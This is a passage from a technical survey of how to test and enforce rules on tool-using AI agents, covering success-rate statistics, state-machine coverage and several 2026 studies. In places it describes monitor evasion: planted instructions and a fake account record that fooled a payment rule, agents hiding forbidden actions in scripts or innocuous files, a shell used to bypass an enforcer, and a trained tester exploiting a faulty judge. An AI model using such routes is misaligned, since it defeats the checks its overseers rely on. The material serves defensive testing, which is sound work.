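AgentAssay is a testing tool by Bhardwaj, an independent researcher and its only author. The tester sets a minimum success rate θ and runs the same test n times. The tool then calculates a range of plausible values for the true success rate, called a Wilson interval. If p̂ is the observed success rate, the interval runs between the two values of

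(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above θ, "fail" if it is all below, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold θ is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The lower end of the interval is 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just over 85%, and the agent passes. With a stricter threshold of 99%, even an agent that never fails needs 381 runs to pass.

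A sequential test can stop sooner than a test with a fixed number of runs because the tester checks the results after every run. AgentAssay uses a sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. For example, a tester could set it to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one, with at most a 5% chance of failing the better agent and a 10% chance of passing the worse one.

1. A score starts at zero.
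2. Each success lowers it by ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118, and each failure raises it by ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693.
3. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Otherwise, the tester runs it again.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. Bhardwaj puts the average at 52 runs for the better agent and 34 for the worse one, compared with 109 for a test of fixed length. Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 runs for each agent, about half the fixed length.

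Bhardwaj's experiments used five models and three kinds of task, and cost $227 for 7,605 runs. In the main comparison, the sequential test needed 22 runs instead of 100, or 78% fewer. But every run in that comparison passed, so the test always stopped after exactly 22 runs and there was never a drop in the success rate for it to detect. The 78% reduction therefore applies to an agent that never fails, and an agent close to the threshold would need many more runs.

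AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints", which summarise a run in 14 numbers, such as how often it used each tool and how much it cost. This method detected 86% of behavioural changes according to the summary table, though the text elsewhere gives 79% and 80%. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a fault, and Bhardwaj had not yet published tests with planted faults. The reported 100% saving comes from analysing stored runs, which Bhardwaj acknowledges can't show whether a new version of an agent is worse.

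Comparing two versions usually takes more runs than checking one. With the same 5% and 10% error chances, AgentAssay's formula for the number of runs of each version is

8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs of each version. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% takes about 2,500, which would cost at least $12,500 at the $5 to $15 that Bhardwaj gives for a complex run on a leading model. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the work. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the same pattern in the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a two-point gain takes about nine passes through the benchmark and a one-point gain about 36.

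Testing many transitions also produces more false alarms. If each of the refund agent's eight permitted transitions has its own test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34%. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test to keep the chance of any false alarm across the whole suite at 5%.

### Choosing inputs that make a visit likelier

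A tester can also reduce the number of runs by raising p. Customer messages that raise p from 2% to 20% cut the runs needed from 149 to 14. *Requirement-Based Testing* (Sankur, Jéron and colleagues, 2026) also treats testing as a game between the tester and the system, and uses that game to choose inputs.

1. Find every state from which the tester can force a visit to the target, or expose a broken requirement, whatever the system does.
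2. Find the states from which one helpful output would lead to one of those. Repeat until no more states can be added.
3. During a run, choose at random among the inputs that force progress or leave room for a helpful output.
4. In one move out of eight, choose any input that keeps the target possible, because the preferred inputs may miss the only route.
5. If the target becomes unreachable, record the run as inconclusive and start again.

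The most effective version combines this strategy with Monte Carlo tree search, which favours inputs that brought earlier runs closer to the target. On the largest of three planning problems, tree search alone reached the target within ten minutes in 3% of attempts. The combined method always reached it, in 15 seconds on average, and random inputs never did. A detailed state machine also improved the success rate. On a clock-synchronisation program with four processes, the rate fell from 100% to 77% when the machine left out one phase of each process's work.

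The programs were deterministic, and each attempt could use up to 50,000 runs, far too many for a live model. Sankur and colleagues show that the method's guarantee of eventually finding a reachable target extends to random systems that a finite Markov chain can describe, but they haven't tested the method on any.

The refund agent's policy machine would give the strategy little guidance because it doesn't specify which customer messages lead to which calls. The tester would have to learn this from earlier runs, which would make the runs depend on each other. Once the strategy has found a message that leads to the desired calls, the tester should fix that message and start a new series of runs to estimate how often it does so.

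### Markov chains learned from runs

A Markov chain is a state machine with a probability on each transition, where the next state depends only on the current one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn such a chain from recorded runs and use it to warn when an agent is likely to do something unsafe. If the runs left state i a total of nᵢ times, and went to state j on nᵢⱼ of them, the estimated probability of going from i to j is

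(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of next states that are possible from i. The added 1 prevents a possible transition from getting a probability of zero just because nobody has seen it yet. If the refund agent left Confirmed 50 times, always by `refund`, the estimate for `look_up` would be 1/52, or about 2%. From the finished chain, a tester can calculate the chance that a run ever takes a given transition, which is the p needed to plan further runs.

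With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of staying safe that ProbGuard estimates from its learned chain is within ε of the true chance. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a guarantee for one property takes 185 to 1,016 runs. A stronger guarantee, covering many properties at once, takes 530 to 100,000 runs for their simulated household robots. This guarantee requires enough visits to every state, so rarely visited states can increase the number of runs.

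An error of ten percentage points is also too large for estimating the risk of rare events, since a true risk of 12% could be estimated as 2%. The figure of 185 runs matches a standard bound, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of one point, the same bound gives 18,445 runs.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 runs per task, so their guarantee doesn't cover their experiments. The warnings still helped the household agent, whose unsafe rate fell from 41% to 14% when it received a warning and could revise its plan. Its task completion also fell, from 59% to 48%.

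The bound also doesn't account for error from a poor choice of states. Suppose a tester records 100 routine refund cases, and each visits the Verified state twice. The agent opens an order on the first visit and closes the case on the second. A chain with a single Verified state would give each action a probability of 50%, which implies that half of all cases close without a refund, although none did. The policy machine can use one state for both visits because it permits the same calls in each, but the agent behaves differently on the second visit.

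*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) checks for this problem by comparing the chain with one whose next step also depends on the previous state. The check chooses the second chain if its better fit justifies the extra probabilities. In the refund example, the previous state is either Start or Confirmed, which separates the two situations perfectly, so the check would reject the simpler chain. On seven simulated sets of runs, the paper's method predicted the share of runs that succeed within any given number of steps with an error of at most 5.3 percentage points. It has not yet been validated on raw runs from benchmarks such as τ-bench.

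### A table of failures by transition

Earlier runs can show where to run more tests. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* (hamel.dev) recommends a table with the last successful state in the rows and the place of the first failure in the columns. In its example, an agent that queries databases failed 12 times between writing a query and executing it, but twice between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry.

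Counts alone can be misleading if the agent visits some transitions much more often than others. The next table adds the number of visits and the 95% Wilson interval, using invented figures for 400 runs of the refund agent.

| Correct next call | Visits | First failures | Failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `confirm` after the customer agrees | 400 | 12 | 3% (2–5%) |
| `refund` on the agreed order | 380 | 2 | 0.5% (0.1–2%) |
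| `look_up` when the customer switches orders | 8 | 2 | 25% (7–59%) |
| `look_up` for a second order after a refund | 4 | 0 | 0% (0–49%) |

Fixing `confirm` would prevent the most failures, and its failure rate is already known fairly precisely. More runs would be most informative in the last two rows. If the tester scripts 100 conversations up to the point where the customer switches orders and the agent fails in 25 of them, the interval narrows to 18–34%. The transition in the last row still needs testing, because zero failures in four visits can't rule out a failure rate of nearly half.

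The table counts only the first failure in each run, so early failures also hide later ones. After fixing `confirm`, the tester should run the whole set again, because more runs will then reach the later calls.

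## Where a finite state machine fails to describe an agent

More runs of the refund agent can't reveal a problem that its table can't represent. The table has one column for `refund`, so a run that pays out 5 dollars and one that pays out 5,000 take the same transition, and either covers it.

Some of the failures below are a problem only for a tester, while others are a problem for an enforcer too. An enforcer checks one action at a time, so it can keep a running total or a list of orders in a database, however long the list grows. A coverage criterion needs a complete list of items to cover, so the machine must be small enough to write out in full.

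### Arguments and infeasible paths

Suppose the company caps refunds at 500 dollars per case and reports any single refund above 300 dollars to its auditors. An extended finite state machine, the kind HEXIS uses, can express both rules with a variable and guards. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) defines each transition as having a guard and an action that updates the variables, and a configuration as a state together with the variables' current values.

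The refund agent needs one variable, `total`, which starts at 0. The transition from Confirmed to Verified splits in two, where *a* is the amount:

| Transition | Guard | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | 1 ≤ a ≤ 300 and total + a ≤ 500 | total := total + a | allowed |
| Large refund | a > 300 and total + a ≤ 500 | total := total + a | allowed and reported |

If all amounts are whole dollars, this is shorthand for an ordinary finite machine. `total` has 501 possible values, and the machine needs a separate copy of Verified, Order open and Confirmed for each of them. With Start and Closed, that makes 1,505 states. The two refund transitions together stand for 125,250 transitions. If amounts were counted in cents, the machine would have 150,005 states and about 1.25 billion refund transitions.

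Nobody would test all of those, so testers cover the drawn transitions and choose a few values for each. *Testing from Finite State Machines* replaces the ten billion possible phone numbers of its directory service with four, assuming that each represents a whole class. For example, one emergency number represents all three, which would be unacceptable for a safety-critical system, according to the chapter.

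In a menu where only the keys 1, 2 and star are meaningful, the model predicted that the service would ignore the emergency number 18. But in testing, the service reacted to the first digit and spelled out a name. Values that belong to the same class in one state may belong to different classes in another. For the refund agent, sensible test amounts are 300, 301, 500 and 501 in a fresh case, and amounts just below and above the remaining cap after an earlier refund.

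Guards also create infeasible paths, which are in the drawing but which no run can take. A path with two large refunds is one example. To find out whether a path is feasible, a tester can walk along it and collect the conditions:

a₁ > 300, a₂ > 300, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 500.

No two refund amounts satisfy all of these conditions. A criterion that requires every sequence of four transitions would still include "large refund, `look_up`, `confirm`, large refund", so no test suite could reach 100% coverage. Whether a sequence is feasible can also depend on the amounts chosen. A large refund followed by a small one works with 301 and 199, but not with 400 and 200.

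A generator can avoid infeasible paths by running the machine while it builds the tests. At each step, the tool in *PTSG* (2022) evaluates the guards with the current values and follows only transitions whose guard is true. It can still reach a dead end. For example, if the first refund is for 500 dollars, the case allows no second refund, and the generator has to start another case to cover the small refund.

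No method can settle feasibility for every extended machine, because whether a machine can reach a given configuration is undecidable when its variables have infinitely many possible values. Two whole-number variables are enough to imitate any computer program if transitions can raise them, lower them and test them for zero, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever reach a given line. When every variable has finitely many values, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. The refund cap is an easy case because it involves only addition and comparison.

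### Handing the variables to a solver

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, use a solver called Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. They start from a company's written manual and a list of tools. A language model turns part of the manual into a model with typed variables, and gives each tool conditions that must hold before and after the call. For the refund cap, the condition at step i would be

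(callᵢ = refund) ⇒ (totalᵢ + aᵢ ≤ 500 and totalᵢ₊₁ = totalᵢ + aᵢ).

Variables that a call doesn't mention keep their values. Separately, the language model writes checks for one task, such as a call that must appear or two calls that must come in a certain order. Z3 then looks for call sequences that pass the checks but break the formal model's preconditions, and for sequences that satisfy the formal model but fail exactly one check. Each sequence it finds points to a possible mistake in the formal model or the checks, and the language model proposes a repair.

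The benchmark contains 285 of the 703 tasks generated in six domains. Anand and colleagues inspected every task that passed automatically and found none in which the model and the checks contained the same invented rule. But one language model wrote both, so it could have misread the manual the same way in each.

The search covers at most 16 calls, because solving takes much longer with a higher limit. For the refund agent, 16 calls are enough for one identity check and five refunds. The search would miss a mistake that appeared only at the sixth refund.

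### Counts, matching payments and nested tasks

The cap keeps `total` finite, but some rules have no natural cap. Suppose the company lets a customer agree to several refunds in advance, and the agent may close the case only after paying all of them. After n agreements, the agent must make exactly n payments before closing the case. Histories with different values of n therefore have different residuals (permitted continuations), so each value needs its own state. Because n has no upper limit, no finite state machine can represent the rule.

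A limit on the number of unpaid agreements makes the machine finite again. With at most ten, the count has 11 possible values.

A count isn't enough, however, if each payment needs its own agreement. If a customer agrees to refunds on orders A and B and the agent refunds A twice, the count is still correct. To prevent this, the machine has to store which orders have an unpaid agreement, so the number of combinations grows with the number of orders. Ten orders give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the machine must also prevent a second agreement and payment for an order it has already refunded, each order can be not agreed, agreed or paid, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

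Delegation adds another kind of memory. Suppose the refund agent can pass a related case to a copy of itself, which can do the same, and each copy reports back to the one that started it. To determine what the agent may do after a report arrives, the machine must store the state of every waiting copy, in order. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that an agent of this type is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton if its context is finite and each task has a limited number of sub-tasks. A pushdown automaton is a finite state machine with a stack, a list of any length that the machine can add to or remove from only at one end.

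Limiting the depth of delegation makes the number of possible stacks finite, so a finite state machine can represent the stack using ordinary states. If each waiting copy can be in Verified, Order open or Confirmed, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ᵈ possible stacks with up to d waiting copies.

| What the machine has to store | Bound | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of refunds so far | 3 per case | 4 |
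| Number of unpaid agreements | 10 | 11 |
| Which orders have an unpaid agreement | 10 orders | 1,024 |
| The same, with at most two unpaid at once | 10 orders | 56 |
| Which orders are agreed and which are paid | 10 orders | 59,049 |
| States of the waiting copies | Depth 4 | 121 |
| States of the waiting copies | Depth 10 | 88,573 |

The complete machine can have several times as many states as the last column shows, because most combinations can occur in more than one row of the original table.

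Limits on how much can be outstanding at once require few states, as the 56 combinations show. The original refund policy needs only five, because opening another order voids the agreement and so there is never more than one outstanding.

An enforcer can easily apply all of these rules by keeping one database record per order and checking it before each payment. A tester can similarly draw a small machine for a single order, with the states Not agreed, Agreed and Paid. Tests of that machine apply to any number of orders, as long as no order affects another. In the carry-over fault, one order does affect another, so some tests still need two orders in the same conversation.

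Viriyasuthee also shows that an agent with a finite context can do anything a Turing machine can if it can go back and rewrite an unlimited external memory. Software can work out which states a pushdown automaton can reach, but no general method can do this for an agent with unlimited rewritable memory. Viriyasuthee's results are purely theoretical, and a company can avoid the problem by limiting the agent's memory.

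### Where a value came from, and when

Two runs can make the same calls in the same order and differ only in where one argument came from. Suppose `refund` takes an account number. In one run, the number comes from the order record that `look_up` returned, and in the other it comes from a message sent by someone who has taken over the customer's email. Both runs refund the same amount and pass through the same states.

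*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) studies rules of this type by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, a program that checks event logs against logical rules about the past. The paper sorts policies into four classes. It doesn't count the violations in each class, but it measures what rules of the first two classes would catch in GPT-4o's runs on the banking tasks of AgentDojo.

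| Class of policy | Example for the refund agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | No refund above 500 dollars | Flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs |
| Relational history | Pay only to an account that `look_up` returned | Flagged 70.0% of successful attacks and 24.0% of harmless runs |
| Timed history | Pay only if the agreement is less than 24 hours old | No result, because the recordings have no timestamps |
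| Meaning of text | The customer's message really was an agreement | Outside the method's scope |

The rule in the first row flags any money transfer that doesn't follow an approval. The recordings contain no approvals, so it flagged every transfer. The rule in the second row flagged only transfers to accounts that hadn't appeared earlier as a sender or recipient. There were only 25 harmless runs, but the direction of the change is well supported. Across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the second rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

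An extended machine can express the relational rule if it stores the accounts that `look_up` has returned, much as Sapien saves a call's result in a variable. The rule also depends on how the machine decides that a value came from a lookup. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in each flagged run, formatted like an account record and containing the attacker's account number. The rule then accepted the payment in 94% of the banking runs. The trick never worked after they changed the rule to trust only values returned by a lookup the agent had made.

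The two versions of the rule gave identical results on the original recordings. A test suite without an attacker therefore can't show the difference between the safe version and the unsafe one, whatever its coverage. For the refund agent, a tester could write a customer message that looks like an order record but contains a different account number. The stronger rule still wouldn't protect against someone who can alter the order database itself.

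Time is easier to add. If an agreement expires after 24 hours, the tester can add an hourly clock signal as another input and split Confirmed into 24 states, one for each hour since the agreement. The machine then has 28 states, or 1,444 with a signal every minute. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test such rules. In one, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the notation can express the rule, but it doesn't measure how often real agents break it.

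Recordings can also lack the event that a rule depends on. Every AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, so the user has no chance to approve anything later. In τ-bench, where the simulated customer keeps talking, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data. To test a rule about approval, a suite needs conversations in which the customer can reply between the proposal and the payment.

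Extra variables don't help with the fourth class. If a customer writes "I suppose I'd settle for a refund, unless you can send a new one", somebody has to judge whether the customer has agreed before the machine can move to Confirmed. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the cases in STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks made up of individually harmless calls, are harmful only because of their text. Such cases are more common in the R-Judge collection, where the researchers' general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

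This limits enforcement as well as testing. A company can avoid the limit in some places by letting only the customer perform `confirm`, for example by pressing a button.

### Shells and other general-purpose tools

Suppose the refund agent gets a sixth tool, `run_shell`, which executes any command on the company's server, and the policy permits it in every state. The table gains five transitions, one from each state back to itself. Tests can cover all five by running a harmless command in each state, such as listing the files in a folder. But a command that contacts the payments system directly could pay a refund in the Order open state, and the enforcer would detect only a permitted `run_shell` call.

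Adding a guard that checks the command's text isn't a reliable fix, because the agent could save the payment command in a file under a harmless name and run the file later. No program can predict in general what another program will do. One transition can therefore have countless effects, and the agent has a second route to making the payment. Similar powers also had a second route in most of the projects that Dai and colleagues reviewed.

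Coding agents face this all the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, examined the instruction files for AI agents in 64 popular software projects and extracted 1,361 policies. They classified each one by what a program would have to observe in order to enforce it:

- 17% concern only reasoning or style, such as explaining a change before making it.
- 38% need an inspection of file contents.
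- 29% need a single event, such as one command or one network connection.
- 16% need a record of several events, such as running the tests before committing code.

Only the last group, policies that span several events, calls for a state machine. These policies are a minority, but 81% of the projects have at least one. They are also the vaguest. Of all policies that a program could observe, 73.6% leave something for the reader to fill in from the project or the current task, compared with 95% of those that span several events. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify the command that runs the tests, so someone has to supply it before there is a transition to cover.

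Zheng and colleagues built a system that moves the checks from tool calls to the operating system. It observes when a process starts another program, opens or writes a file, or makes a network connection, and it attaches labels that spread from one process or file to the next. A rule can forbid a commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to the code, which has the same form as "no refund unless the customer has agreed since the last `look_up`".

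The comparison with checks on tool calls used 38 rules and five generated runs for each, two that complied and three that broke the rule. The agent broke it through a direct tool call, a script it had written, or a harmless-looking file that contained the forbidden action. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of those in harmless-looking files. ActPlane's misses came mainly from the rules. After a language model revised the rules once using the missed cases, detection rose to 94.7%, though on the same violations that had prompted the revisions.

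ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, nearly always because a rule was too broad. And it can miss an action that is done another way. A rule that matches the program `git` misses a different program that does the same job, although ActPlane can still detect the resulting file writes and connections.

For the refund agent, monitoring at the operating system level could detect any connection to the payments system, whichever tool opened it. This would cover the routes missing from the table, but if the connection were encrypted, the amount and order number would be hidden. A simpler fix is to give the payment password only to the code behind `refund`. The shell then can't make payments, and the original table again describes every way money can leave the company.

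### Tools that appear during a run

Some agents can discover new tools while they work. If a server starts offering `issue_credit`, which gives the customer store credit, the refund table needs a sixth column. The completed machine grows from 25 transitions to 30 and from 125 transition pairs to 180. Even if the tests and the enforcer stay the same, a suite that covered everything now covers 83% of the transitions and 69% of the pairs.

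An enforcer can handle this safely by refusing any tool that isn't in its table, but this blocks useful tools until somebody fills in their columns. That default needs its own test. In the textbook's model of the directory service, the service ignores every input the model doesn't list. When the testers pressed the hash key by itself, the real service treated it as a phone number with no digits and played an error message. The chapter concludes that a tester should write down the expected response to every input in every state.

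A tester can add an invented tool name to the suite, but can't test a tool that doesn't exist yet. A new tool may also have the same effect as an old one, as `issue_credit` partly does. MANTRA, too, works from a fixed list of tools. For agents without such a list, some testers measure coverage of something other than transitions.

### Hidden state in the model's context

Suppose two customers have each agreed to a refund on order A, so both runs are in Confirmed. In the second run, a fraudster has planted a sentence in the order record telling the agent to open order B next. The table rightly has one row for both runs, but the model will probably call `refund` in the first and may call `look_up` in the second. A test suite that visits Confirmed only with clean records would never reveal this difference.

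The tester could split Confirmed into two states, one for records with planted instructions and one for records without. But the model's next call may also depend on the length of the conversation, the customer's tone or a note saved from an earlier case, and the tester has no way to tell when to stop splitting.

Viriyasuthee proves that a deterministic language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, though real models are not deterministic. Each state of that machine is the entire content of the context. A context of one million tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, can be filled in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different ways.

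Any practical state is an abstraction that groups many situations under one label. *Testing from Finite State Machines* presents this as a design choice, not a defect. In one of its examples, two variables with ten values each give 100 internal states, which the tester groups into three visible ones. The tester uses the variables to determine exact inputs and expected outputs, but runs algorithms such as the postman tour on the three visible states, where they are fast.

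### How much a coarse label loses

In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) measured the loss for agents doing a real task. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether 2,737 warnings from a code scanner were genuine, in 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps in total. Dar used text patterns to sort the steps into 29 behaviours, such as reading the flagged code or recovering from an error, so each run became a path through a state machine.

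An uncertainty of b bits is equivalent to a choice among 2ᵇ equally likely options. Without any information about the run, the uncertainty about the next behaviour was about 4.2 bits, or roughly 18 options. Knowing the current behaviour reduced it to 3.3 bits, or about 10 options. Also knowing the previous behaviour reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits.

For these agents, a machine whose states are single behaviours predicts the next step almost as well as one whose states are pairs of behaviours. This favours the simpler machine, since pairs would need up to 841 states instead of 29. The evidence comes from one task with four models. It doesn't rule out other kinds of hidden state, because with either machine, predicting the next step remained about as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely options.

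The labels leave out some information that clearly matters. When Dar grouped the final steps by the subject of the code instead, all four models were right only about a quarter of the time on certain web-page and network warnings, and almost always right on code that wasn't part of the product. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek R1 read the same three files in the same order and consulted the same reference entry but reached opposite verdicts, and their paths through the machine did not show the disagreement.

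An average over all steps also can't settle whether a rare violation depends on history. Suppose the refund agent reaches Order open from Confirmed in one visit out of 1,000, because the customer has switched orders, and from Verified in all the others. Suppose too that the model always tries `refund` straight away after a switch, and never otherwise. The previous state then predicts every violation perfectly. Yet on average it reduces the uncertainty about the next call by only

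−0.001 · log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 · log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

This is about half of the 0.02 bits that look negligible in Dar's result, but a company with 100,000 such visits a month would see 100 attempted violations. Mistakes about as rare occur in Dar's data. DeepSeek R1 drew a conclusion from a failed or empty search in at least 5.6 of every 1,000 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in almost none.

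Coarse labels are still a good way to decide where to look. Dar reports five faults that users found in production by grouping similar steps. In one case, searches had returned nothing in many runs because the search tool wrongly treated valid patterns as having no match. No single run had looked faulty, because the agents usually found another way to finish. A tester of the refund agent could use the five states in the same way, then read the runs within each state and split any state where the agent behaves differently for a reason that matters.

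Hidden state limits testing of the agent but not enforcement, because an enforcer can refuse a call whatever led the model to try it. But an enforcer can't make calls that the model omits. When Anand and colleagues ran six models on their 285 tasks, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a call that the agent never made, or never made with the right arguments. An enforcer can catch such an omission only if a later call depends on the missing one. For example, an enforcer using the refund table refuses `close` in Confirmed, but it can't stop an agent from abandoning the case there.

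## Other units of coverage and the evidence on fault detection

Huo and colleagues suggest that coverage for agents should include prompts, memory, delegation and effects on the environment, as well as patterns of tool use. Several research groups now count units other than transitions, but their coverage percentages aren't comparable because each group uses a different denominator.

### Instructions in a skill

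*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) counts the instructions in a skill, the kind of document that HEXIS compiles. It rewrites each testable instruction as a constraint with a condition and a required behaviour. For example, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use Excel formulas. A run covers the constraint if the condition arises, even if the agent then breaks the instruction. An agent that works out a total in Python and pastes it in has therefore covered the constraint but failed it, while an agent that never adds a calculated value hasn't covered it.

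One constraint for the refund agent could be that if it opens another order after getting an agreement, it must get a new agreement before paying. The routine refund case doesn't cover this constraint, because the customer never switches orders.

A language model generated the initial constraints, and people then corrected, split and merged them. This produced 4,283 constraints for SkillsBench, a benchmark with 87 tasks and 202 skills. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then labelled each run. In a sample of 359 cases, its labels matched people's labels 89% of the time on whether the run covered the constraint. Two people agreed 98% of the time.

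| Agent program and model | Tasks solved | Constraints covered |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 52.9% | 38.7% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.2% | 45.5% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0% | 43.7% |

These figures are averages over single runs, so a constraint that only one of three repetitions covers counts as one third. Coverage usually means the share of constraints that at least one run covers, and that share is probably higher.

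The agents that solved more tasks didn't cover more constraints, but each agent's successful runs covered more than its failed ones, by 10 percentage points on average. The reported coverage ranges are 50–61% for successful runs and 42–48% for failed ones. Claude Code's overall coverage of 38.7% is below both ranges, which is impossible if all three figures average the same runs in the same way, so the gap between successful and failed runs is weaker evidence than it appears.

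Tan and colleagues also used the failed constraints to repair the skills by making the ignored instructions more prominent. When they repeated the failed tasks, an average of 16% succeeded. Some of those tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group with unchanged skills.

### How often a rule applied

A rule that applied once and a rule that applied 400 times both count as covered. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, therefore reports how many runs made each rule applicable and, separately, how many broke it. The data are 456 recorded runs from the telecom part of τ²-bench, four for each of 114 tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The 20 rules come from the benchmark's policy and troubleshooting guide. Five of them are:

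| Rule | Runs where it applied | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Make at most one tool call per message | 456 | 0 |
| Check data usage before selling extra data | 181 | 0 |
| Check the bill again after a payment | 83 | 2 |
| Check the network before working on the SIM card | 47 | 18 |
| Don't restore a line after reading that its contract has ended | 32 | 30 |

Every rule applied in at least one run, so rule coverage is 100%, yet the agent broke 13 of the 20 rules. The choice of denominator matters most for the rule in the last row, which the agent broke in 7% of all runs but in 94% of the runs where it applied. The benchmark's own scoring counted 22 of the 30 runs in which the agent broke this rule as successes.

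The first row has no violations in 456 runs, but that doesn't rule out a low violation rate. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 0.7%. But runs of the same task resemble each other, so Huang counts the 114 tasks instead, which gives a limit of 2.6%.

An agent can also follow a rule but defeat its purpose. In one run, the agent followed the second rule by checking the customer's usage before charging them for an extra gigabyte. But it had twice read that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, and had told them they had plenty left.

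Some violations may be unfair to the agent, because four of the 20 rules depend on which fault the benchmark had planted, and the agent had no access to that information.

### Rules that a tester managed to break

Some rules rarely apply unless a tester steers the conversation towards them. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to do this by playing a customer of a flight-booking agent that has 8 tools and 20 policies. During training, the model earns a reward each time the agent breaks a policy. The reward is smaller for the second violation of the same policy in a conversation, and later violations earn nothing. The model also earns rewards when the agent breaks a policy it has rarely broken before, and for sounding like a real customer.

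Coverage here means what share of the 20 policies the agent broke at least once in 50 conversations of up to eight customer messages. An agent that never broke a policy would score 0%, however thorough the testing. The measure is useful for comparing testers on the same agent, but not for judging whether a test suite is adequate.

| Simulated customer | Policies broken |
|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 5% |
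| Large model without training or examples | 35% |
| Large model with a few examples | 45% |
| Small model trained with PROBE | 55% |
| Large model that simply cooperates | 60% |

The last row weakens the case for adversarial training. The agent broke one more policy with the cooperative customer than with the trained one, because the cooperative customer let it complete its bookings. With one of the trained testers, the agent made 461 searches but only three bookings and no cancellations. In one conversation, a tester kept asking for eight seats, but the agent never called the booking tool, so the limit on passengers never applied. PROBE's measure doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the agent reached the limit and respected it, but Huang's separate counts would.

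PROBE also shows what can happen when a tester optimises coverage with an unreliable oracle. A language model originally judged four of the policies, and the best trained testers scored 60%. When two people labelled 208 of its judgments, the model agreed with them on only 40%. In that sample, none of the violations it had flagged for the explicit confirmation rule was real. One tester learned to exploit this error. Its flagged violations of that rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a deterministic check confirmed none of them. Mishra and colleagues then rescored all the testers with deterministic checks, which gave the figures in the table.

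### Specifications about time

Linear temporal logic can express rules about order in a form that software can check. Its operators include G ("always"), F ("eventually"), Y ("at the previous step") and S ("since"). The refund rule becomes

G(refund → Y((¬look_up ∧ ¬refund) S confirm)).

In words, whenever the agent calls `refund`, it must have called `confirm` earlier, with no `look_up` or `refund` in between.

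Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, check such formulas against recorded runs. The formulas can refer to calls, arguments, results, and the state of files or other parts of the environment during the run. For each run, the software computes when each basic statement was true, and a model checker then uses these values to check whether the formula holds.

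A language model wrote 956 specifications of successful completion for 200 tasks. After spot checks, people revised 128 of them, mostly because they were too strict. If task i has Mᵢ specifications and a run satisfies sᵢ of them, the completion rate over N tasks is

(1/N) · Σ sᵢ/Mᵢ.

This is the share of specifications satisfied, which can differ greatly from the share exercised. An agent that never calls `refund` satisfies the refund formula because the condition "whenever the agent calls `refund`" is never met. To measure coverage, a tester would have to count the runs in which the left side of the arrow became true, as Huang does for rules.

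The results also show why the timing of the software's observations of the environment matters. In one example, a script creates a forbidden folder and a later step deletes it, so the final state looks clean. When Fu and colleagues kept only the final state in a set of test runs that contained attacks, the security verdict changed in 25% of the runs. The completion verdict changed in 15% of the runs, but the completion rate fell only from 87.4% to 85.9% because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

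### Variety of tool sequences

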